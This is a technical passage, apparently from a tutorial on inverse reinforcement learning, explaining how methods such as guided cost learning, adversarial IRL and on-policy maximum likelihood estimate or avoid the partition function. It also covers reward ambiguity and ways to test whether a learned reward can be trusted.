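This is ordinary logistic classification. A network computes R(τ), the program subtracts log q(τ), and b is the bias term with its sign reversed. The best p̂ is now the expert's distribution regardless of the sampler, which may make training more stable. For p̂ to sum to one, b must equal log Z. The formula doesn't enforce this, so the right value has to be learned during training. Statisticians call this approach noise-contrastive estimation.

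### Why the classifier maximises the same likelihood

The discriminator minimises the average of −log y over the demonstrations plus the average of −log(1 − y) over the samples. The proof covers the discriminator's bias, then its gradient, then the sampler's loss.

The derivative with respect to b is zero when y averages one half over the combined set. Substituting the formula for y and rearranging gives

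e^b = average over the combined set of exp(R(τ)) / [½p̂(τ) + ½q(τ)]

The right-hand side is an importance-sampling estimate of Z. Half of the pool is demonstrations, and the denominator is a fusion distribution that uses the current model as the demonstrations' density. Since p̂ contains b, b appears on both sides, and training solves the equation gradually.

In the toy problem, the discriminator can be fitted to the ten demonstrations and the four uniform draws that missed τ₁. With the rewards fixed at 3, 1, 0 and 0, and after adjusting for the unequal numbers of demonstrations and draws, the discriminator's best bias gives an estimate of 15.3 for Z. The four draws alone gave 5.7, and the true value is 24.80. The earlier estimate of 22.2 from the same fourteen trajectories used the correct Z in the density of the demonstrations, whereas the discriminator has to use its own current estimate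 of Z.

For the reward's parameters, each demonstration pushes its own reward up with strength 1 − y, and each sample pushes its own down with strength y. Rearranging the terms gives

(average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − (average of 2y∇R over the combined set)

The factor 2y is the trajectory's importance weight divided by e^b. At the best bias, e^b is the average weight, so the gradient is the self-normalised likelihood gradient. Since y can't exceed one, no trajectory can have more than twice the average weight, whereas weights based on q alone are unbounded. In the toy example, the push on τ₁ is +0.05 instead of the +0.70 from the four draws alone, though the exact value is −0.11. The limit controls noise but doesn't correct for trajectories missing from both the demonstrations and the samples.

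The sampler minimises the average of log(1 − y) − log y, which combines two common GAN losses. This quantity is the negative log odds, c(τ) + log q(τ) + b. Its average is the expected cost minus the entropy of q, plus a constant that the sampler can't change. The sampler therefore has the same objective as the controller in guided cost learning.

### What the equivalence requires

The learner must be able to compute q, the sampler's density. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a standard discriminator that does not account for q. Once the policy matches the expert, that discriminator outputs one half everywhere and no longer contains a usable reward.

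The gradients match only if b has its best value for the current reward. A program that trains b and the reward together meets this condition only approximately. The proof also treats the denominator ½p̂ + ½q as a constant when differentiating the sampled likelihood, although p̂ depends on the reward. This is valid because the denominator only describes where the samples came from.

The estimate of Z is unbiased only if the density used for the demonstrations is correct. Finn, Christiano and colleagues call the estimate unbiased and say it needs no assumptions about the generator, but early in training the current model gives the wrong density for the demonstrations. Suppose the learner starts with a reward of zero for all four toy trajectories, so that Z is 4, and uses the mostly-A sampler. Even with unlimited data from an expert with the true rewards, the best bias b gives an estimate of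 2.59. The error disappears once the reward fits the demonstrations, so b becomes a trustworthy estimate of log Z only towards the end of successful training.

### From whole trajectories to single actions

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) reported what they believed was the first implementation of the trajectory-level discriminator, and found that it worked poorly. They attributed this to the high variance of estimates over whole trajectories and said that the discriminator easily overfits, which leaves the policy with little to learn from.

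A likely reason is that the log odds add up one term per step, so small differences between the sampler and the model accumulate. If the log density ratio differs by 0.05 per step on average, the log odds reach 50 after 1,000 steps, and y is within about 10⁻²² of zero or one. The discriminator then classifies every trajectory with near certainty. It also has few examples, since 50 demonstrations provide only 50 positive ones. Splitting the same demonstrations into single steps would provide 50,000, although neighbouring steps are far from independent.

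Adversarial IRL, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, therefore classifies pairs of a state and an action:

y(s, a) = exp(F(s, a)) / (exp(F(s, a)) + π(a | s))

F is a learned function and π is the current policy. There is no separate bias, because F has to represent a normalised probability in every state. At the optimum, F(s, a) is the log of the expert's action probability, which equals Q(s, a) − V(s) in soft value iteration. V(s) is the log of the partition function over all trajectories that continue from state s. Adversarial IRL replaces the single unknown normaliser for whole trajectories with one for each state, which the network learns as part of F.

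Fu and colleagues compared the two versions on four simulated control tasks, with GAIL as a further baseline. Each method received 50 demonstrations, and the trajectory-level version had the same number of samples as the others. The scores are average total rewards over five runs.

| Task | Trajectory-level discriminator | Adversarial IRL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −204.7 | −226.0 | −179.6 |
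| Ant (four-legged walking) | 460.6 | 1,238.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 139.1 | 140.2 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −670.7 | 1,839.8 | 1,642.8 | 1,811.2 |

On Swimmer, the trajectory-level version did no better than random actions, which scored −11.5. On Ant, it covered about a third of the distance between random and expert performance. The differences are far too large for tuning alone to explain. However, the experiment did not test the original guided cost learning algorithm, which has a structured cost and extra penalties. The results show that a trajectory-level discriminator needs more than a generic reinforcement learning setup provides.

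How well adversarial IRL works also depends on the setup. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, left it out of their main benchmark because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. They used a different policy optimiser and only one demonstration per task.

### What the per-action version gives up

A trajectory weight corrects for every choice that led the sampler to a state, whereas the per-action discriminator corrects only for the action taken there. In the toy problem, the mostly-B sampler reaches state A 10 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the soft policy under the true rewards. Trajectory weights would therefore make visits to A count about nine times as much. Adversarial IRL has no equivalent correction, because its derivation uses the sampler's state distribution in place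 of the model's. The two distributions agree once the sampler's policy is soft-optimal for the current reward.

Gleave and Toyer prove that the discriminator's gradient matches the likelihood gradient, up to a factor of two. Their proof assumes deterministic dynamics, no discounting, an F that already has the form Q − V for some reward, and a policy that is soft-optimal for that reward. Under these conditions exp(F) equals π, so the discriminator outputs one half for every action. The proof therefore covers only the case in which the weights don't need to correct anything. They point out that F may never have the form Q − V during training, so the result doesn't establish convergence. They regard it as an intuition for why the method often works.

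The learned function also mixes the reward with the environment's dynamics. In the toy problem, the action that leads to A has F = −0.08 and the one that leads to B has F = −2.52, although neither earns any reward itself. Suppose the two actions are swapped, so that the first now leads to B. For a planner that relies on F, going to B now totals −0.78 (−0.08 plus −0.69, summed before rounding), while going to A and taking the best action there totals −2.64. The planner therefore goes to B and earns nothing, although a reward of 3 is still available at A.

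To separate the two, Fu and colleagues restrict F to the form

F(s, a, s′) = r̂(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where r̂ is a reward that depends only on the state, h is a second learned function and γ is the discount factor. If the method finds the global optimum, r̂ equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the soft value V plus a constant. The network h thus learns the log partition function of the remaining trajectory instead of estimating it from weighted samples.

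This result requires deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state. The environment must also be decomposable, which roughly means that any two states can be linked by a chain in which consecutive states share a predecessor. A grid in which every action moves to a neighbouring cell fails this condition. If its cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so a black cell and a white cell never share a predecessor. Adding an action that stays in place fixes this. Fu and colleagues say that their test environments meet the condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks do.

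In one test, Fu and colleagues learned a state-only reward from a four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130.3 with the reward from adversarial IRL and −43.4 with the reward from the trajectory-level version, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward.

### Sampling from the soft-optimal policy

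If the sampler is exactly the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, all importance weights are equal, so a plain average over its trajectories can replace the weighted one in the likelihood gradient. On-policy methods rely on this. Zeng and colleagues alternate between one policy update and one reward update:

1. Estimate the soft value Q(s, a) of the current policy under the current reward.
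2. Form a new policy with action probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. Draw one demonstration, and run the new policy to collect one trajectory.
4. Change the reward's parameters in the direction of ∇R for the demonstration minus ∇R for the policy's trajectory.

In large problems, a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, replace steps 1 and 2.

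Path-integral IRL drops 1/q but keeps exp(R), and equal weights don't justify this. With a perfect sampler in the toy problem, doing so would count the reward twice and raise the estimated probability of τ₁ from 81 to 98 per cent.

The on-policy method also avoids the lottery problem, because a learned Q averages over the outcomes in many recorded transitions, and the policy's tickets win at the lottery's real odds. At the true θ of 1, the policy therefore earns the same average payment as the expert, and the gradient is zero. For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that their likelihood problem is the dual of maximum causal entropy IRL.

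### Exchanging variance for bias

In practice, the policy is never exactly soft-optimal, and a plain average does not correct for the difference. Drawing more samples reduces the variance of the gradient estimate but does not remove this bias. With a uniform policy in the toy problem, the unweighted gradient for τ₁ is 0.70 − 0.25 = +0.45, although the exact gradient is −0.11.

The weights would remove most of this bias with enough samples, but the number required grows quickly with trajectory length. In the earlier Gaussian example, suppose the policy's deviations have a standard deviation 10 per cent larger than the model's, and the feature is the total squared deviation.

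| Numbers per trajectory | Effective sample size of 1,000 weighted trajectories | Error of the plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 466 | +21% |
| 350 | 4.7 | +21% |
| 3,500 | less than 10⁻¹⁹ by the formula | +21% |

Weighting is clearly better for short trajectories, but for long ones the plain average's 21 per cent error may be preferable to weights that leave almost no usable samples. If the policy's standard deviation were twice the model's, however, the plain average would be four times too large at every length. On-policy methods therefore depend on keeping the policy close to the soft-optimal one.

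A lasting error in the policy distorts the learned reward. Suppose the optimiser uses a temperature of 2 instead of 1, which makes the policy proportional to exp(R/2) over trajectories. The learner doubles the reward to compensate, and the policy still matches the expert. The reward can therefore have the wrong scale even when the policy imitates the expert well.

The same trade-off arises in image generation. Finn, Christiano and colleagues describe an energy-based model by Taesup Kim and Yoshua Bengio that omits importance weights because it does not require the generator's density to be computable. Its estimate of the partition function is biased until the generator samples correctly from the energy-based model.

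Zeng and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots, with one demonstration each and six random seeds. With a state-only reward, it reached between 79 and 101 per cent of the expert's score. The closest competitor, f-IRL, also learns a state-only reward, and the differences ranged from 2 per cent in f-IRL's favour to 3 per cent in the new method's favour. These are good results for unweighted samples, but Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their method with one that uses trajectory weights, so the results don't show which kind of error matters more on these tasks.

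### Convergence guarantees

For a fixed reward, each repetition of steps 1 and 2 shrinks the policy's error by a constant factor. Because the reward also changes during training, Zeng and colleagues update it in small steps, so that these repetitions can remove most of the error before the reward changes much.

Their theorem sets the size of the reward step in proportion to K^(−σ), where K is the total number of iterations and σ lies between 0 and 1. The policy's error, measured by the largest difference in log action probability, is of order K^(−1) + K^(−σ) when averaged over the run. The average squared gradient is of order K^(−σ) + K^(σ−1) + K^(−1). A larger σ makes the reward steps smaller, which keeps the policy accurate but slows learning of the reward. With σ = ½, both quantities shrink like 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many iterations.

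A small gradient means the reward is near a stationary point of the likelihood. For a linear reward, this is the global optimum because the likelihood is concave, but for a neural network it may be a poor solution. The theorem also assumes that every policy mixes quickly over the states, and that the reward's gradient is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. Networks with ReLU activations violate the smoothness assumption because ReLU has a kink at zero. The analysis uses the exact soft Q, so it does not cover the soft actor-critic version in the experiments.

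Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, object that the analysed algorithm cannot run without a model because it needs exact values and infinitely long trajectories. They replace both with samples. Each simulated trajectory continues after every step with probability γ. The chance of reaching step t is then γᵗ, so the undiscounted sum of rewards along these finite trajectories has the same average as the infinite discounted sum.

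The number of simulated steps their method needs depends on the goal:

- About 1/ε² steps give a reward for which the expert is within ε of optimal, apart from the error that remains because no reward in the chosen class fits the expert perfectly.
- About 1/ε⁴ steps give a reward whose optimal policy is within ε of the expert's action probabilities in every state, with a similar allowance for misfit.

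Halving ε therefore requires four times as many steps for the reward guarantee and sixteen times as many for the policy guarantee. The policy guarantee requires more because the shortfall in value bounds only the square of the difference between the policies.

The assumptions are restrictive. States and actions must be finite, the reward must be linear in known features with bounded weights, and the learner needs a simulator that can start from any state and action. The policies must adequately cover the states that optimal policies for the learned rewards visit often. The policy guarantee also requires the expert to visit every state. Renard and colleagues re-estimate Q for every state-action pair in each iteration, which would be infeasible for the robot arm with 10¹⁴ cells. Their guarantees hold on average over runs rather than with high probability, and they report no experiments. The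 bound also has no term for the number of demonstrations, so it seems to leave out the error from having only a few.

Both theorems concern how well a reward explains the demonstrations. Several rewards may explain them equally well, so neither theorem shows that the learned reward is the expert's true one.

### Which methods still estimate Z

The methods differ in whether they estimate the partition function at all, and so in what can go wrong.

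| Method | How it handles Z | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy IRL, guided cost learning, *rePIRL* | Weighted average over sampled trajectories | Uneven weights and missing trajectories |
| Trajectory-level discriminator | Trainable bias | Overconfident classification of long trajectories |
| Adversarial IRL | Learned normaliser for each state, inside F | No correction for how often the sampler visits each state |
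| On-policy maximum likelihood, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | No estimate | A policy or planner that does not match the current reward |

In work from 2025 and 2026, *rePIRL* weights its sampled solutions and *HAD-Gen* sums over planner-generated trajectories, while the recursive method does not estimate Z.

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small random steps, make trajectory weights harder to use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Diffusion Models with Energy-Based Models* (2024) applies maximum-entropy IRL to these models. Each denoising step typically has a known Gaussian density, so a learner can compute the density of a whole sequence. But many sequences can end in the same image, so the image's density is an integral over all of them. If the reward depends only on the finished image, the usual weight exp(R)/q requires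 that integral. A learner can weight whole sequences instead, but it must then choose a distribution over the sequences that lead to each image, and the weights tend to become more uneven with each added step.

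## How to tell whether a learned reward can be trusted

A learned reward can be wrong even if the estimate of Z is perfect. Suppose the expert in the toy problem really has rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the learner computes Z exactly but has only the ten earlier demonstrations, of which seven are τ₁, two are τ₂ and one is τ₃. The best fit puts τ₁ ahead of τ₂ by ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25 instead of 2, and it lowers the reward of τ₄ without limit because τ₄ never appears. More demonstrations would correct both errors, but errors from a poor estimate of Z remain until the samples used to estimate it improve. Some errors remain even with unlimited demonstrations and an exact Z, because different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour.

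### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

In the toy problem, the reward for going to A is 0, and the rewards for the two actions available there are 3 and 1. Adding 3 to the reward for going to A and subtracting 3 from the reward for each action there changes these rewards to 3, 0 and −2. Every trajectory keeps its total reward, so Z is still 24.80 and the likelihood of any set of demonstrations stays the same.

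This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′, where h can be any function of the state. Here h is 3 at A and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting (γ = 1), the terms for intermediate states cancel along a trajectory, leaving only h at the end minus h at the start. With deterministic dynamics and one start state, unlimited demonstrations determine R(τ) for every possible trajectory up to a shared constant, because R(τ) = log p(τ) + log Z. They don't determine how R(τ) divides among the steps.

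The division matters when the environment changes. Suppose someone swaps the two first actions, the same change that misled a planner relying on F in adversarial IRL. If the learned reward gives 3 for taking the action that used to lead to A, the planner takes that action, arrives at B and gets nothing. If it gives 3 for arriving at A, the planner still goes to A. Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping through the next state doesn't change the optimal or soft-optimal policies under any dynamics. But we can't tell from the original demonstrations which version the learner has found, since that action always led to A.

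Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that is consistent with a given soft-optimal policy π. At a temperature of 1, they are

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v(s′) after taking a in s)

where v can assign any number to each state. Whatever the choice, v turns out to be the soft value function of the resulting reward. The policy therefore carries no information about the value function, and each choice of value function gives a different reward.

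Their numerical test had 10 states and 5 actions, so there were 50 rewards to learn. A policy supplies four independent probabilities per state, or 40 in all, which leaves ten degrees of freedom in the rewards. The learner received the exact transition probabilities and the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95. The learned rewards reproduced the policy with errors of around 10⁻⁴ but were clearly wrong, even though the test had no sampling error or shortage of data.

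In an appendix, Cao and colleagues apply the result to guided cost learning. They regard its changing sampler as a way to reduce variance, which does not remove the ambiguity. If the reward may differ at every time step and the transitions are random enough, the maximum-likelihood reward is log π(a | s) plus a constant for each step. This is the function that adversarial IRL learns as F, so this reward may fail for an agent with different transition probabilities.

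### Evidence that removes the ambiguity

Cao and colleagues repeated their test with a second policy, which was optimal for the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25. An agent that cares little about the future reveals more about its immediate rewards. With both policies, the learner recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Two environments with different transition probabilities can also determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough. If they are nearly the same, the equations may still have a unique solution, but small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

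A finite horizon can also help if the reward is the same at every time step, as the cost is in guided cost learning. The future matters less as the end approaches, so changes in the expert's policy over time help separate immediate rewards from later ones. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay in its start state, and it can reach every state within d steps. Cao and colleagues prove that a horizon of d + 1 steps then determines the reward up to a constant, provided the learner knows the policy at every time step and any reward for the final state. This doesn't help in the toy problem because the agent can visit each state at only one time.

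Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also remove the ambiguity, but the true reward might not have that form. Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any state-only reward can explain the policy. There must be a single value function for which, in every state, the log ratio of any two actions' probabilities equals γ times the difference between the expected next-state values after those actions. They also tighten the condition that Fu and colleagues gave for recovering a state-only reward, because Fu and colleagues did not specify precisely what role the available actions play. In an environment with only one action, for instance, watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward, however well the states connect.

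### Where neither demonstrations nor samples went

The sampled gradient gives no direct information about trajectories that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the samples, so their learned reward depends on the function class and the regulariser. If each trajectory had its own reward parameter, the parameters for these unseen trajectories would keep their initial values. A linear reward or a neural network instead extrapolates from the trajectories in the data.

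Suppose the four toy trajectories are drives at speeds of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and a fifth drive, τ₅, leaves the road at a speed of 6. Let the reward be θ times the speed, plus ω if the car leaves the road, with true values of θ = 1 and ω = −11. The expert almost never chooses τ₅, and the sampler never drives that fast. The off-road feature is then zero in every demonstration and sample, so the gradient for ω is zero. If ω starts at zero, it stays there, even with a penalty on large weights.

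| Trajectory | Speed | Leaves the road | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 3 | No | 3 | 3 |
| τ₂ | 1 | No | 1 | 1 |
| τ₃ | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| τ₄ | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| τ₅ | 6 | Yes | −5 | 6 |

A policy trained from scratch on the learned reward will choose τ₅ and drive off the road. The sampled estimate of Z is about 24.80, but the true value under the learned reward is 24.80 + e⁶ ≈ 428. An exact computation would give τ₅ a probability of 0.94 and so push ω down strongly.

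An adaptive sampler may find the same error. Suppose it gives τ₅ a probability of 0.01 and otherwise follows the model. Then 100 draws include τ₅ at least once with probability 0.63. If τ₅ appears exactly once, its normalised weight is 0.94, so the update nearly matches the one from an exact Z. The weights θ and ω both fall at first, then θ recovers as ω continues to fall. Once θ is back at 1 and ω is below −3, a planner prefers τ₁ again. This correction doesn't happen if the sampler can't reach a speed of 6, or if training ends before it does.

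The reward's function class must also be able to express the correction. If the reward had no off-road feature, adding τ₅ to the samples would lower θ from 1 to about 0.10. A planner would still choose the fastest drive, because the weight on speed would remain positive.

An exact Z corrects a reward that is much too high in a region the agent can reach. It barely corrects one that is too low, because the model gives trajectories through that region almost no probability, so the ranking of bad options stays unreliable. An exact Z doesn't constrain the reward in states the agent can't reach. If a road is closed during all the demonstrations, its learned reward comes entirely from extrapolation, and a planner may rely on that reward once the road opens.

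Gleave and Toyer point out that asking a person to compare trajectories avoids the ambiguity about unvisited states, though it takes more of that person's effort. A single comparison between τ₁ and τ₅ would expose the error in the example. Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards, would keep every value of ω that fits the data and the prior allows. The designer could then see that ω is uncertain, but the method has so far worked only in fairly simple environments.

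### Why a successful policy does not validate its reward

Guided cost learning uses the controller's samples to correct the reward in the regions the controller visits, so the controller's success is little evidence that the reward is accurate elsewhere. A controller fitted to the demonstrations might also do the task well before the learner has fitted any reward, so its later success could have little to do with the reward.

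The policy improved under a series of rewards, so the final reward may not be enough to learn the task from on its own. The robot's much poorer almond-pouring after reoptimisation shows how large the difference can be. Finn and colleagues suggest that running cost learning again in a new situation works better because the demonstrations cover only a few of the ways the task can vary, and samples from the new situation help to show which differences matter for success. This is a good reason to keep learning the reward while the robot practises, but success in the new situation is then not a test of the old reward.

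### Checking the estimate of Z

The most direct test compares the sampled estimate with an exact one on a small problem. Both computations should use the same reward so that any differences come only from sampling. The comparison should cover the gradient as well as log Z. The exact algorithm by Snoswell and colleagues suits this test because it handles random transitions and trajectories of different lengths. It pads short trajectories with an artificial state that adds no reward, so computing time grows linearly with the length of the longest trajectory instead of quadratically. This made training about ten times faster on a 16-state grid and about a hundred times faster on a larger one.

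Agreement between the sampled estimate and the exact value on a small problem is good evidence that the program has no mistakes, such as a missing density correction. The estimate may still be inaccurate for long robot trajectories, because the importance weights become more uneven with every step. Lengthening the small problem's horizon as far as exact computation allows would at least show how quickly the error grows.

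In large problems, an independent sampler can re-estimate Z under the finished reward. It should target trajectories the training sampler might have missed, for example by starting from a different controller or training a new one on the learned reward. In the driving example, a sampler that covers τ₅ would raise the estimate of log Z by about 2.85. Effective sample size and the k statistic can't reveal this error, since both use only the trajectories the original sampler drew.

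If two estimates disagree, the higher one is usually more credible. The weights are positive and Ẑ is unbiased, so by Markov's inequality the chance that Ẑ is at least k times the true value is at most 1/k. The chance that an estimate of log Z is too high by 3 or more is therefore at most 5 per cent. No similar limit applies to estimates that are too low. This argument requires correct densities and samples that were not used to fit the reward. Even if the estimates agree, both samplers may have missed the same region.

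Discrete problems with deterministic dynamics allow a check that takes even less computation. Z is a sum of positive terms, so it can't be smaller than exp(R(τ)) for any possible trajectory. Finding τ₅ once, by any method, shows that Z is at least 403 and that the estimate of 24.80 is wrong. In continuous problems, a single trajectory doesn't give a lower bound on Z, because a very high peak can contribute little to the integral if it is narrow enough.

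Another check is to repeat the fit with a different q. With correct weights and enough samples, the choice of sampler should not affect the learned reward. The comparison should use differences in total reward between the same held-out trajectories, since constants and potential shaping can make the rewards of single steps differ harmlessly. Neural networks also vary with their random initialisation, so isolating the sampler's effect requires several runs with each sampler. Two fits can still share an error that comes from the function class, the regulariser, or trajectories that both samplers miss. In the driving example, every sampler that never leaves the road gives ω = 0.

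### Recovering a known reward

With synthetic demonstrations, an experimenter can test the whole method against the true reward and vary one source of error at a time. Adding demonstrations while computing Z exactly shows how much error comes from limited data. Replacing the exact Z with a sampled estimate shows how much error the sampler adds. Any error that remains with plenty of data and an exact Z comes from ambiguity in the reward, the function class or a mismatch between the expert and the model.

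Snoswell and colleagues ran the exact version of this test on three problems with between 10 and 500 states. For each problem, they trained an optimal policy on the known reward, sampled demonstrations from that policy and learned a reward from the demonstrations. They then found the optimal policy for the learned reward, used the known reward to calculate the value of each state under both policies, and summed the differences to get the error. The error fell as the number of demonstrations grew.

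In the 16-state grid, where the outcome of a move is partly random, the error did not fall to zero. Even the optimal policy reached the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes. When the experimenters kept only the successful demonstrations, the error disappeared. This is probably because the trajectory-level model overestimates the probability of lucky outcomes, as in the lottery example, and the filtered demonstrations overrepresent those outcomes too.

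Results on the same grid give some evidence of how much an inaccurate gradient matters. With 50 unfiltered demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55, compared with 634 and 597 for two published versions of the older approximate algorithm. A wrong gradient can therefore produce a poor reward even in a tiny problem, though these figures don't apply to importance-sampled gradients because neither approximation used sampling.

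Comparing policy values in the original environment won't reveal every error in a learned reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged but makes the soft-optimal policy more or less random. A method that learns the true reward scaled by one half can therefore pass the test and still give wrong probabilities for the expert's behaviour. The test also can't detect a shaped reward that would fail under different dynamics.

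Reward-distance measures compare the rewards themselves. The best known is equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. EPIC converts each reward to a standard form in which potential shaping cancels, then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Because correlation ignores scale, EPIC also cannot detect that a learned reward is half the true one.

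The choice of distribution can determine the EPIC distance. For the driving example, a simplified version of EPIC correlates the total rewards of whole trajectories. The true and learned rewards are identical on the first four trajectories, so the distance over those four is 0. Adding τ₅ and weighting all five equally gives a correlation of −0.60 and a distance of 0.89. Standard EPIC also averages the reward over random combinations of states and actions, some of which may be impossible in the environment. A learned network can output arbitrary values for the impossible combinations and distort the distance. Outside synthetic tests, the true reward is not available, so EPIC can only compare learned rewards with each other.

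### Training a new policy in new conditions

Reoptimisation tests the reward more directly because it trains a new policy from scratch, without help from the controller that was trained alongside the reward. The test conditions should differ from the training conditions in the ways that matter for later use. If the new policy succeeds, the reward was good enough to guide that search in those conditions. A more powerful search algorithm might still reveal an error in the reward.

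A new policy can fail at the task because the learned reward is wrong or because the search for a policy fell short. Comparing its score under the learned reward with those of successful demonstrations in the same conditions helps to tell which. If the failed policy scores higher, the reward is at fault, as with τ₅, which scores 6 while the expert's best drive scores 3. If it scores lower, the search has not found the best behaviour for that reward, and the failure is little evidence about the reward itself.

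Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this test into a training objective. They consider a set of environments with the same reward but different dynamics. For each one, they compute the soft-optimal policy for the learned reward and measure how far it falls short of the expert's policy under the true reward. The learned reward's error is the largest of these shortfalls, so a reward that fails badly in one environment has a large error even if it does well in the others.

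Villin and colleagues' learner chooses the environment in which the expert gives the next demonstrations. It first cycles through all the environments, then repeatedly picks the one whose demonstrations would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. To find those parts, it uses the curvature of the soft value function, which measures how strongly the optimal policy reacts to a change in the reward. Where the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations from that environment can help. They trace such cases to potential shaping and unreachable states.

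After n rounds, the largest shortfall is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of how many environments the set contains. This guarantee holds only after the initial cycling phase, and the bound on the length of that phase grows with the number of environments. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward, and its rewards also transferred best to dynamics outside the set.

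These results cover ambiguity and limited data, but not sampled partition functions. The loss contains the exact soft value of the optimal policy, which corresponds to log Z when the dynamics are deterministic. The theory also assumes finite states and actions, a linear reward with known features, and a learner that knows how random the expert is. A robot that estimates Z from a few hundred trajectories could still use the same worst-case test in a simulator with a known reward, but the sampling error in Z would add to the shortfall.
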